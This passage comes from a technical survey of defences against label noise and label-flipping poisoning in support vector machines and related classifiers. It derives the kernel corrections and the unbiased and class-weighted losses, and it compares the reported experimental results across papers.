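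expected Qᵢⱼ = (1 − S)·Qᵢⱼ for i ≠ j, and expected Qᵢᵢ = Qᵢᵢ.

For μ = 0.1, the product of two labels has the right sign 82% of the time and the wrong sign 18% of the time. The factor is therefore 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and S = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The user multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the matrix by 0.64 and runs an ordinary SVM solver on the result. The new matrix is (1 − S) times the old one plus S times its diagonal. Neither part has a negative eigenvalue, so the problem stays convex.

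Putting the new matrix into the objective and dividing by 1 − S gives

maximise over α:  (1/(1 − S))·Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ − ½·(S/(1 − S))·Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ)αᵢ².

The last term, which is new, penalises the squares of the influences. Suppose two almost identical examples have the same label. The ordinary SVM's objective is nearly the same whether their influences are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1. The sum of squares is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the new term pushes the corrected SVM towards equal influences. As a result, more examples become support vectors, and the boundary depends less on any few of them.

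Biggio and colleagues call the method a heuristic and offer no guarantee that it is optimal. It also assumes that labels flip independently with equal probability, which is an odd model of an attacker.

The word "correction" is also questionable here. If the true labels are flipped uniformly at rate μ, the noise already multiplies the off-diagonal entries of Q by 1 − S on average. An unbiased estimate of the true matrix would therefore divide those entries by 0.64 in the example above. The method multiplies them by 0.64 instead, which shrinks them a second time and makes sense only as an expression of doubt about the recorded labels. Dividing could give the matrix negative eigenvalues and so make the training problem nonconvex.

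### What the correction does to the loss

A change of variables, which goes beyond the 2011 paper, shows more plainly what the corrected SVM minimises. Let αᵢ = αᵢ′/(1 − S). After dropping a common factor, the objective becomes

maximise over α′:  Σᵢ αᵢ′ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ′αⱼ′Qᵢⱼ − ½·(S/(1 − S))·Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ)αᵢ′²,

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ′ ≤ C(1 − S) and the same equality constraint. This is an ordinary SVM with two changes. Each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix grows by a factor of 1/(1 − S), and the cap on each influence falls from C to C(1 − S). For μ = 0.1, the diagonal grows by a factor of 1.56 and the cap falls to 0.64C.

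Translating this back into the primal form gives a smoothed hinge loss. For a kernel with K(x, x) = 1, such as the RBF kernel, the loss is zero for margins of 1 or more. Below that it is a parabola,

((1 − S)/(2S))·(1 − z)²,

until the shortfall 1 − z reaches S·C, and from there it is a straight line with slope C(1 − S). The steepness of the loss at an example's margin is that example's influence α′. The table gives it for μ = 0.1.

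| Margin z | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.1, ordinary SVM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C = 0.1, corrected | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| C = 100, ordinary SVM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C = 100, corrected | 0.18 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 19.6 |

At C = 0.1 the parabola covers shortfalls only up to 0.036, so the correction does almost nothing except lower C to 0.064. At C = 100 it covers shortfalls up to 36, and an example's influence on the boundary falls from 100 to less than 2. But the correction never removes the influence of badly misclassified examples. Their influence still grows with the size of the error, whereas a clipped loss has the opposite effect. The smoothed hinge is also a convex potential, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it when the score is linear.

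When μ is close to 0.5, S is close to 1, the off-diagonal entries almost vanish, and the examples no longer interact. If the classes are also the same size and K(x, x) is constant, every example has the same influence. Apart from scale and a constant, the score is then the average similarity of x to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones. In the feature space, the weight vector points from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive class.

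Uniform noise barely changes that direction. If a fraction ρ of each class has flipped labels, the difference between the recorded class means is, on average, 1 − 2ρ times the true difference, so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. An attacker can change the direction by flipping the labels of examples far from the middle of their class. Because the rule uses only the class means, it can also classify poorly when every label is right. Van Rooyen and colleagues later derived the same classifier from an unusual convex loss.

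### When the correction is likely to help

Biggio and colleagues showed that manipulated training data can subvert an SVM and proposed correcting its kernel matrix to make it more robust. They described the work as a preliminary investigation.

The shape of the smoothed hinge suggests that the correction's benefit should depend heavily on C. At a high C, each misclassified example can strongly influence the boundary, and the correction removes most of that influence. At a low C, the ordinary SVM already limits this influence, and limiting it further can cause underfitting. Someone who suspects wrong labels may therefore get much of the benefit just by choosing a smaller C, without estimating μ. Even with μ set to 0.5, the labels still determine the sign of each example's contribution to the score. The result is the equal-influence classifier just described, if the classes are balanced and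 K(x, x) is constant.

### Other ways to spread the influence

Later work looked for better ways to spread influence over more examples. In *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2017) compared the 2011 correction with an older SVM variant and a new one of their own.

The older variant is the least-squares SVM, which Suykens and Vandewalle introduced in 1999. It minimises

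½‖w‖² + (c/2)·Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²,

where c plays the part of C. Because y² = 1, the squared error equals (1 − z)², a parabola in the margin with its lowest point at z = 1. Each example's influence is c times its error, so almost every example has some influence, including those that the classifier gets comfortably right. A margin of 3 costs as much as a margin of −1.

The least-squares SVM is closely related to the 2011 correction. Solving the least-squares problem adds 1/c to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and with an RBF kernel, c = 1.78 adds the same amount as μ = 0.1 does in the 2011 correction. However, the least-squares version doesn't cap the examples' influences, and its loss has no flat section for margins above 1. An example with a margin of −10 has a loss of 121 before multiplying by c/2, compared with 11 for the hinge. Because the squared loss is more sensitive to large errors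 than the hinge, any robustness has to come from the opposing influence of well-classified examples and from a small c.

Demontis and colleagues' own design, the infinity-norm SVM, penalises only the largest influence:

minimise over α and b:  maxᵢ |αᵢ| + C·Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), with f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

Once one example has an influence of 2, raising all the others to 2 adds nothing to the penalty, so the penalty does not favour relying on a few examples. Unlike in an ordinary SVM, the labels do not fix the signs of the αᵢ, so a positive example mislabelled as negative can still contribute to the score with the same sign as its positive neighbours. The training problem is a linear program, and it works even with similarity functions that are not valid kernels for an ordinary SVM.

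Demontis and colleagues justify the infinity norm with a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor on the hinge loss. Under mild conditions, minimising the worst-case loss over a bounded set of changes to the inputs is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights, and the shape of the set determines the norm in the penalty. If the total change across a few entries is bounded, the penalty uses the infinity norm. Demontis and colleagues treat a small number of flipped labels as a sparse change of this kind. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns changes to the inputs rather than the labels.

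They first tried all four SVMs on a two-dimensional problem with 60 training points and 40 test points. An attacker with full knowledge of the system flipped 18 of the training labels (30%), choosing them to rotate the decision boundary as far as possible.

| Test error | Ordinary SVM | 2011 correction | Least-squares SVM | Infinity-norm SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
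| 30% of labels flipped | 60% | 48% | 38% | 15% |

The ordering is striking, but it comes from one small data set with 40 test points, where a 15% error rate means six errors. Demontis and colleagues also regularised the methods differently, setting C to 1 for the first two and to 0.01 for the other two. They set S to 0.1 for the 2011 correction. They define S as μ(1 − μ), which makes μ about 11%, whereas the 2011 definition includes a factor of 4 and would make it about 3%. Either way, they tuned the correction for far fewer flips than the attacker made. In other experiments they report runs with S = 0.5, which is impossible under their definition because μ(1 − μ) cannot exceed 0.25.

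Those other experiments used six public data sets, including ionosphere, sonar and breast-cancer data, with C from 0.001 to 100 and up to half of the labels flipped. The best C varied across data sets. The least-squares and infinity-norm SVMs did best at low C, and Demontis and colleagues judge the infinity-norm SVM more secure than the least-squares SVM on all six data sets. The infinity-norm SVM also had the highest accuracy under deliberately chosen label flips in a test on about 17,000 PDF files, roughly 12,000 of them malicious. The features in that test counted calls to 736 JavaScript functions.

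### Reducing the influence of suspicious examples

Spreading influence evenly has the drawback that mislabelled examples get a share too. A learner that can detect which labels look wrong could reduce the influence of those examples only. The SVM in *A Mathematical Programming approach to Binary Supervised Classification with Label Noise* (2020) relabels suspect examples while it trains. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) keep the recorded labels but cap each example's influence separately, at C multiplied by a weight between 0.1 and 1.

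The weights come from local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours and r_max is the largest of them, the estimate is

LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ/r_max)).

The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is about 1.7 for an example with four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. With neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5, because none is close and all four are at almost the same distance. An example whose label an attacker has flipped will often have this second pattern of distances to other examples with the same recorded label, because it lies among members of the opposite class, some way from the examples that share its label.

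Weerasinghe and colleagues turn this into a defence, K-LID-SVM, in four steps:

1. Replace ordinary distance by 1/K(x, x′) − 1, using an RBF kernel. In the original input space the classes may be too intermingled for LID to separate flipped examples from the others.
2. For each example, compute LID among examples with the same label and among those with the opposite label, and take the ratio.
3. Estimate how these ratios are distributed among flipped examples and among untouched ones, and compute how much more likely each example's ratio is under the second distribution than under the first.
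4. Fit a smooth curve that converts the ratios into weights, so that the most suspicious examples get about 0.1 and ordinary ones about 1, and train a weighted SVM.

The third step needs examples of both kinds. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest simulating an attack, asking an expert to check a subset, or relying on experience with similar data. In their experiments they used what they call a grey-box system, in which the learner has the two distributions but not the type of attack. The other methods in their comparison had no such information.

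### Independent re-tests

The same experiments are the broadest independent test of the 2011 correction. Weerasinghe and colleagues called it LN-SVM, fixed μ at 0.15, and compared it with an ordinary SVM, a least-squares SVM and K-LID-SVM. They used five public data sets and one of simulated radio traffic, with 364 to 1,500 training examples in each.

They flipped up to 30% of the labels in five ways: at random, for the points nearest to the boundary of an SVM trained on clean labels, for the points farthest from it, and by two optimised attacks. The first attack, alfa, searches for the flips that most increase the difference in loss between classifiers trained with and without them. The second, alfa-tilt, which comes from *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015), searches for the flips that turn the boundary the most. The following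 are the reported errors, averaged over the six data sets and over flip rates from 0% to 30%.

| Flipped labels | Ordinary SVM | 2011 correction | Least-squares SVM | K-LID-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.8% | 25.3% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Nearest to the boundary | 20.3% | 28.9% | 20.7% | 17.9% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 31.3% | 33.7% | 28.0% | 26.6% |
| alfa | 31.4% | 32.6% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
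| alfa-tilt | 33.5% | 36.6% | 28.6% | 28.2% |

The corrected SVM made more errors than the ordinary one in 24 of the 30 combinations of data set and attack. Random flips match the assumption behind the correction, and there it was worse on all six data sets. Three of its six wins came on the radio data. (Its reported errors under alfa and alfa-tilt are identical on two of the data sets, which may be a copying mistake.)

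The choice of C may explain some of this. Weerasinghe and colleagues give one pair of values for C and γ per data set, chosen by cross-validation, and on three of the sets C was 1,024. With μ = 0.15 and an RBF kernel, the correction reduces the influence of an example on the boundary from 1,024 to about 1. That is a drastic change to an already tuned classifier, and the corrected SVM would probably have needed a different γ. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about the best the method can do, but better evidence about what happens when someone adds the correction to an SVM that already works well, which is the use suggested by the description "simple kernel matrix correction".

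The least-squares SVM beat the ordinary one in 20 of the 30 combinations, but its lower average error under the stronger attacks comes mostly from two data sets. On the radio data under alfa-tilt, its error was 22.8%, compared with 42.8% for the ordinary SVM. Under random flips on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the least-squares SVM's error rose to 12.8%, while the ordinary SVM's was 0.6%.

K-LID-SVM had a lower error than the ordinary SVM in all 30 combinations, sometimes by a lot. On MNIST under alfa-tilt, it reduced the error from 17.1% to 6.6%. The comparison favors K-LID-SVM, however, because it uses knowledge of the distributions for flipped and untouched examples. The method was also less effective at a flip rate of 30%, where these distributions overlapped so much that most examples got the same low weight, making it close to an ordinary SVM with a smaller C.

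Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, re-tested both methods while evaluating a defence of their own. They set the noise parameter of the 2011 correction to the share of labels they had flipped, which a real user would not know. Their synthetic data set, Moon, has 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, and they flipped labels far from the boundary of a linear classifier. With C = 10, the accuracies at the end of training, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

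| Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | 2011 correction | K-LID-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 75.5% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.0% |

Even with the right μ, the correction helped at only one of the five levels, and by less than a percentage point. K-LID-SVM did slightly better than the ordinary SVM up to 15% and worse above that, a much weaker result than its designers obtained.

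Bal and colleagues also classified 50,000 film reviews as positive or negative, training the SVMs on numerical summaries of the text from RoBERTa, a language model. They flipped the labels of the most influential reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, the ordinary SVM reached 85.8% accuracy, the corrected one 85.2% and K-LID-SVM 85.9%. The corrected SVM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at every level of flipping from 10% up. RoBERTa had already learned from clean labels to distinguish positive from negative reviews, which may be why the SVMs stayed so accurate with or without a defence.

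## Unbiased loss estimators and class-weighted losses, 2009 to 2018

The 2011 kernel correction uses a noise rate to weaken the influence of the recorded labels. Someone who knows the noise rates can also use the noisy labels to compute a loss that equals, on average, the loss on the true labels. Stempfel and Ralaivola (2009), in *Learning SVMs from Sloppily Labeled Data*, did this for the hinge loss under class-conditional noise. Their algorithm, SloppySvm, minimises an estimate of the objective that an SVM would have on clean labels. The estimate isn't convex, and they minimised it with heuristics that aren't guaranteed to find the best solution.

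In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues extended the idea to other losses, worked out which ones stay convex and proved bounds on the resulting error. They also proposed a simpler method that only changes the relative weight of errors on the two classes.

### Deriving the corrected loss

Let ℓ(t, y) be the loss for a score t when the label is y, and let c(t, y) be the corrected loss, which the learner will compute from recorded labels. The corrected loss should have the right average whichever class the example truly belongs to. A true positive keeps its label with probability 1 − ρ+, and a true negative keeps its label with probability 1 − ρ−, so this requirement gives two equations:

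(1 − ρ+)·c(t, +1) + ρ+·c(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1)

ρ−·c(t, +1) + (1 − ρ−)·c(t, −1) = ℓ(t, −1).

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − ρ− and the bottom one by ρ+, then subtracting, removes c(t, −1). The factor left in front of c(t, +1) is (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) − ρ+ρ−, which simplifies to 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. The same steps with the roles exchanged give the other value:

c(t, +1) = [(1 − ρ−)·ℓ(t, +1) − ρ+·ℓ(t, −1)] / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

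c(t, −1) = [(1 − ρ+)·ℓ(t, −1) − ρ−·ℓ(t, +1)] / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

For the logistic loss the result is very simple. Because log(1 + e^z) = z + log(1 + e^(−z)), the loss at margin −z exceeds the loss at margin z by exactly z. Under uniform noise the corrected loss is therefore

log(1 + e^(−z)) − ρz/(1 − 2ρ),

the ordinary logistic loss minus a multiple of the margin. With unequal rates, the multiple is ρ+/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−) for examples recorded as positive and ρ−/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−) for those recorded as negative.

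Suppose ρ = 0.3 and an example has a margin of 2 under its true label. Its clean logistic loss is 0.127.

| Loss | Label recorded correctly (70%) | Label flipped (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.727 |
| Corrected logistic | −1.373 | 3.627 | 0.127 |

The corrected loss has the right average, but its two possible values differ by 5 instead of 2. Its standard deviation is 2.29, compared with 0.92 for the ordinary loss, so a learner needs more examples to estimate the average accurately.

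### Which losses stay convex

The formula subtracts one convex function from another, so the corrected loss may not be convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that it is convex if the original loss has the same second derivative at z and −z. The corrected loss then has that second derivative too, because the coefficients (1 − ρ−) and −ρ+ sum to the divisor. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, as does a version of the Huber loss that equals (1 − z)² between −1 and 1, zero above 1, and a straight line below −1. This Huber loss is a possible starting point for someone who wants a loss that, like the hinge, is zero for examples classified correctly by a comfortable margin.

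All the curvature of the hinge loss is at its corner at z = 1, and it has no matching corner at z = −1. With ρ = 0.3, the corrected hinge has these slopes:

| Margin | Below −1 | Between −1 and 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of corrected hinge | −1.75 | −2.5 | −0.75 |

The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right. Here it falls from −1.75 to −2.5 at z = −1, so Stempfel and Ralaivola's loss is not convex.

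Natarajan and colleagues showed that, for linear classifiers with weights of limited length, the corrected hinge loss can in principle be nearly minimised even though its sample average isn't convex. The expected corrected loss equals the clean hinge risk, which is convex in the weights, so with enough data the sample average is close to a convex function. If the two differ by at most ε everywhere, the largest convex function that lies below the sample average is never more than 2ε below it. Minimising that function gives weights whose average corrected loss is within 2ε of the minimum. However, Natarajan and colleagues concede that this function is generally difficult to compute, so the result is not a practical way to train a corrected SVM.

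Their online algorithm is easier to use. It handles one example at a time, combining the gradients for the recorded label and the opposite label in the same proportions as the corrected loss. The combined gradient equals the clean gradient on average, so the method needs only the original loss to be convex and works for the hinge loss. After n examples, its expected average excess loss over the best fixed weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

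### What the bound promises

The main guarantee concerns f̂, the function with the lowest average corrected loss in an allowed family F. With probability at least 1 − δ,

clean risk of f̂ ≤ lowest clean risk in F + 4·L_ρ·R(F) + 2·√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The risk here is the expected surrogate loss, not the error rate. R(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the family, a measure of how well its members can fit random labels. For linear functions with bounded weights and inputs, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. L_ρ limits how steep the corrected loss can be. If the original loss has slope at most L, then

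L_ρ = L·(1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|)/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

Under uniform noise this is L/(1 − 2ρ), or 2.5L for ρ = 0.3, the steepest slope in the table for the corrected hinge. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 triples it, and keeping the middle term the same then takes nine times as many examples, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's guarantee. (The last term, as printed, assumes a loss whose values span an interval of length 1. The range of the corrected loss also grows with the noise, so this term should grow too.)

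The corrected logistic loss also solves the four-point problem that Long and Servedio used to show that every convex potential can fail under label noise. With ρ = 0.1 and each point present under both labels in the proportion 9 to 1, its average over the noisy data equals the clean logistic loss for any weights. The weights (2.92, 3.54), which minimise the ordinary logistic loss on the noisy data but misclassify two of the points, give an average of 0.444. The weights (20, 0) classify all four points correctly and give 0.235, and scaling them up brings the average as close to zero as one likes. The theorem still holds because the corrected loss, though convex, is not a convex potential. It keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas a convex potential approaches zero.

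The same property causes trouble on finite samples. Suppose a fraction q of the copies of an input have flipped labels, and the classifier gives that input an increasingly large score on the correct side. The average corrected logistic loss then changes by about (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) per unit of score, so if q is below ρ by chance, the loss falls without limit. When each input occurs only once, q is either 0 or 1, and a model flexible enough to treat every input separately can push the training loss toward minus infinity by fitting every recorded label. The guarantee avoids this by limiting the family F. The problem is serious enough in deep networks that *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves this form of correction out of its main analysis as numerically unstable.

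A correct average also doesn't help to decide which labels are wrong. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal classes, a quarter of the recorded negatives are truly positive, but the rates alone don't identify which ones. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, define regret as a mismatch between the mistakes a learner can anticipate from noisy labels and those it actually makes. They show that training with an unbiased loss still leaves unanticipated mistakes, even when the noise model is correct. These mistakes matter little to someone who cares only about overall accuracy, but a good deal to a doctor deciding whether to trust one prediction. They propose drawing many plausible versions of the clean labels, training a model on each, and flagging the people for whom the models are likely to be wrong.

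### Restoring the decision threshold with weights

The second method of Natarajan and colleagues leaves the shape of the loss alone. Unequal flip rates move the decision threshold, because noisy η is (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·η + ρ−. An ordinary learner predicts "positive" only when

η > (1/2 − ρ−)/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

For rates of 0.3 and 0.1 the cut falls at η = 0.667.

Unequal costs can move the cut back. Let a missed recorded positive cost 1 − a, and let a recorded negative that the classifier calls positive cost a. Calling an input negative then has an expected cost of (1 − a)·(noisy η), and calling it positive costs a·(1 − noisy η). The second is cheaper when noisy η is above a. To put the cut at a clean probability of 1/2, set a to the value of noisy η there:

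a = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)/2 + ρ− = (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2.

In the example a = 0.4, so a missed recorded positive has a weight of 0.6 and a false alarm has a weight of 0.4. Missed positives get more weight because, with these rates, a recorded negative is more likely to be a mislabelled positive than a recorded positive is to be a mislabelled negative. The weights depend only on the difference between the two rates. Rates of 0.2 and 0 give the same weights as 0.3 and 0.1, and overestimating both rates by the same amount doesn't change the weights.

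These weights do more than fix the best possible classifier. They make the noisy weighted risk a straight-line function of the clean error rate, for every classifier. To see this, compare the two possible predictions at a single input. Under the weighted noisy loss, calling it negative costs more than calling it positive by

(1 − a)·(noisy η) − a·(1 − noisy η) = noisy η − a = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·(η − 1/2).

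Under the clean 0-1 loss the corresponding difference is η − (1 − η) = 2·(η − 1/2). The first is always (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)/2 times the second. Averaging over inputs gives

noisy weighted risk = ((1 − ρ+ − ρ−)/2)·(clean error rate) + a constant,

where the constant depends on the data and the noise but not on the classifier. For η = 0.6 in the example, the weighted costs are 0.276 and 0.216. They differ by 0.06, which is 0.3 times the clean difference of 0.2.

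In his survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), Diochnos explains that random classification noise preserves the expected ordering of candidate classifiers. Unequal noise rates between the classes can break that ordering, and class weights restore it. The ordering holds within any family of classifiers, so minimising the weighted 0-1 loss exactly would be noise-tolerant.

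### Why biased SVMs work, and where they don't

Practitioners had been using such weights for years without this justification. Natarajan and colleagues cite a biased SVM from 2003 that learned to classify text from positive and unlabelled examples. It treats the unlabelled documents as negatives and gives more weight to errors on the labelled positives. In the terms used here, ρ− is zero and ρ+ is the share of positives that nobody labelled. If that share is one half, noisy η is η/2, which never exceeds 1/2, so an unweighted learner with enough data and a flexible model gains nothing by classifying any document as positive. The formula gives a = 0.25, which weights errors on labelled positives three times as heavily as errors on unlabelled documents and returns the decision threshold to η = 1/2.

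Weighting also keeps a convex loss convex, so it can be done in any SVM package with adjustable class weights. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that biased SVMs and weighted logistic regression are provably noise-tolerant.

That claim needs a qualification, because the linear relation holds for the 0-1 loss but the learner minimises a surrogate. Under uniform noise a is 1/2, so both classes have the same weight and the weighted method is the same as the ordinary one. It therefore fails on Long and Servedio's four points just as the ordinary logistic loss does. The error bound accounts for this with a term that measures how far the best function in the family falls short of the best function of any kind. Natarajan and colleagues write that term as a difference in weighted 0-1 risk, which is zero on the four points because a linear classifier gets them all right. Their proof, however, controls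 the difference in surrogate risk, which isn't zero there. Read with the surrogate term, the theorem is consistent with the counterexample and guarantees noise tolerance only when the family is rich enough for the surrogate.

The corrected loss recovers the clean surrogate risk of every function in the family, but it has higher variance and requires both noise rates. Class weights correct only the decision threshold, but they require just one number and suit flexible models when the noise rates differ between classes.

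### The 2013 experiments

The most quoted result comes from "banana", a two-dimensional data set with curved, overlapping classes. A weighted SVM reached 90.8% accuracy on clean labels, 90.6% with 20% of the labels flipped and 88.5% with 40% flipped. Both classes had the same noise rate, so the weights are equal under the theory and, as Natarajan and colleagues note, the method reduces to a regular SVM. The result is good evidence that an ordinary SVM with a flexible boundary can withstand a lot of random noise, but it doesn't show that weighting helps. On a linearly separable synthetic set, the corrected logistic loss reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped, but Natarajan and colleagues give no score for the uncorrected loss on the same data.

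The broader comparison used six public data sets and three noise settings, with rates ρ+/ρ− of 0.2/0.2, 0.3/0.1 and 0.4/0.4. Each score is an average over three splits, with noisy labels for training and tuning and clean labels for testing. The corrected logistic loss beat the weighted SVM in 10 of the 18 cases, tied in three and lost in five. Some gaps were large, with the corrected loss leading by 84.44% to 57.04% on Heart at 0.3/0.1 and the weighted SVM leading by 94.31% to 87.80% on Thyroid at 0.2/0.2.

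These gaps look much less informative in light of a 2018 journal article, *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*. In it, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues reran the SVMs with two kernels, added a seventh data set and included the uncorrected methods that the 2013 paper had left out.

| Accuracy | Heart, 0.3/0.1 | Thyroid, 0.2/0.2 | Diabetes, 0.4/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected logistic, 2013 and 2018 | 84.44% | 87.80% | 65.89% |
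| Weighted SVM, 2013 | 57.04% | 94.31% | 65.89% |
| Weighted SVM, 2018, linear kernel | 77.53% | 81.94% | 68.84% |
| Weighted SVM, 2018, Gaussian (RBF) kernel | 77.04% | 92.23% | 52.86% |
| Ordinary logistic, 2018 | 81.73% | 82.54% | 67.62% |
| Share of the larger class | 55.6% | 69.8% | 65.1% |

On Heart, the lead of 27 points shrinks to 7, and the ordinary logistic loss comes within 3 points of the corrected one. The weighted SVM scored 57.04% in 2013, about the same as always predicting the larger class, so it had probably failed for an unrelated reason, such as a badly chosen kernel width. On Thyroid, the weighted SVM wins with a Gaussian kernel and loses with a linear one. The noise there is uniform, so the weights should not have affected the results.

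The two papers also give different kernels for the corrected logistic scores. All 18 of the 2013 scores reappear unchanged in 2018, but the 2013 caption lists a Gaussian kernel and the 2018 caption lists a linear one. If the later caption is right, the 2013 table compared a linear classifier with a kernel one.

On Diabetes with 40% of the labels flipped, both methods scored 65.89% in 2013, close to the 65.1% that a classifier would get by always predicting "negative". The weighted SVM was also close to this baseline on German, a credit data set with 70% negatives, where it scored 68.40% at all three noise settings. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 article that classifiers tuned for accuracy tend to favor the majority class when the noise is high.

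Under the theory, the weights should be unequal only in the 0.3/0.1 setting. In that setting, the 2018 results for the weighted and ordinary SVMs are identical in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the weighted SVM is slightly worse in the other. Tuning is probably the reason, because accuracy on noisy validation labels is highest at the threshold that the weights are supposed to move. Weighted logistic regression did a little better, gaining 5.4 points on the breast-cancer data and 1.4 on German, but it changed by about half a point or less on the other five datasets.

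Supplying approximate noise rates directly would avoid the tuning. Natarajan and colleagues shifted the assumed rates by 0.1 to 0.4 to test how such errors affect the corrected logistic loss and the online algorithm. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, but on average it mostly stayed close to the accuracy with the true rates. Staying close is not a very demanding test, however, on data where always predicting the larger class already scores 65% or 70%.

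### Other measures of performance

A classifier that always predicts "negative" can have a low error rate and still be useless for finding a disease. The 2018 article therefore extends both methods to any measure that is a weighted combination of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. For each measure, the best classifier compares η with a threshold δ, which depends on the measure and sometimes on how common the classes are. The threshold is 1/2 for the error rate, and 0.2 if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

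The corrected loss needs little change, because the user can apply the correction to a loss that already includes the desired costs. For the weighted loss, the new value of a is again the noisy probability that corresponds to the clean threshold:

a = ρ− + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·δ.

With rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and δ = 0.2, a is 0.22. The learner should weight a missed recorded positive about 3.5 times as heavily as a false alarm, instead of the 4 times that would be right on clean labels. The linear relation between noisy and clean risk also holds when both risks are weighted. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives a similar correction for another family of training objectives and extends it to multiclass problems.

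Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on truly positive inputs and the accuracy on truly negative ones, can be maximized without knowing the noise rates. The 2018 article calls it the AM measure, for arithmetic mean. A constant prediction scores 50% on it, however unequal the classes. The best threshold for η is π, the overall share of positives. Noise changes π to (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·π + ρ− and changes η by the same formula, so an input is above the noisy threshold exactly when it was above the clean one. A user can therefore set a to the share of positives among the recorded labels.

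By that standard the corrected logistic loss did poorly in the experiments. Compared with ordinary logistic regression, it had the higher accuracy in 16 of 21 cases but the lower balanced accuracy in 16 of 21. With 40% of the labels flipped, it lost on all seven data sets. Its balanced accuracy on the six original sets was between 51.5% and 56.6%, barely better than a constant answer, whereas the uncorrected loss scored between 57.1% and 75.9%. (The accuracy and balanced accuracy may come from separately tuned classifiers. On Thyroid the corrected loss has 83.1% and 53.2%, which one classifier could hardly achieve when 70% of the examples are negative.)

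The strongest evidence for the correction comes from Spambase, the largest dataset in the comparison, with 4,601 emails. At noise rates of 0.3/0.1, the corrected loss raised accuracy from 72.4% to 89.3% and balanced accuracy from 76.8% to 88.3%. In theory, the correction should do well on a large sample with unequal noise like this one, but an ordinary linear SVM with no correction still reached 88.6% accuracy and 88.3% balanced accuracy.

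## Symmetric losses and the one convex exception, 2013 to 2015

The corrected loss needs both noise rates, and the weighted loss needs the difference between them. Under uniform noise, some losses need neither. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, proved this for the 0-1 loss, and Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, found a general condition. (The journal versions followed in 2013 and 2015.) The loss must be symmetric, meaning that for every score t

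ℓ(t, +1) + ℓ(t, −1) = K,

where K is a constant. A flipped label then turns a loss of ℓ into K − ℓ. If R(f) is the clean risk, it follows that

noisy risk of f = (1 − ρ)·R(f) + ρ·(K − R(f)) = (1 − 2ρ)·R(f) + ρK.

When ρ is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, and neither it nor ρK depends on f. So in any family of functions, the one with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. For the 0-1 loss, where K = 1, this is the formula behind Angluin and Laird's result, and noise again shrinks the gaps between classifiers' risks.

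Natarajan and colleagues' correction turns a symmetric loss ℓ into (ℓ − ρK)/(1 − 2ρ), which is the same loss shifted and rescaled, so the learner does not need to know the noise rate.

*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that the minimiser of a symmetric loss gives the more likely class but not its probability. This limitation holds even when every label is right. At an input with class probability η, the expected loss is (2η − 1)·ℓ(t, +1) + (1 − η)·K. The best score t therefore makes ℓ(t, +1) as small as possible if η is above 1/2 and as large as possible if it is below, so an input with η = 0.51 gets the same score as one with η = 0.99.

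### Nonconvexity is not enough

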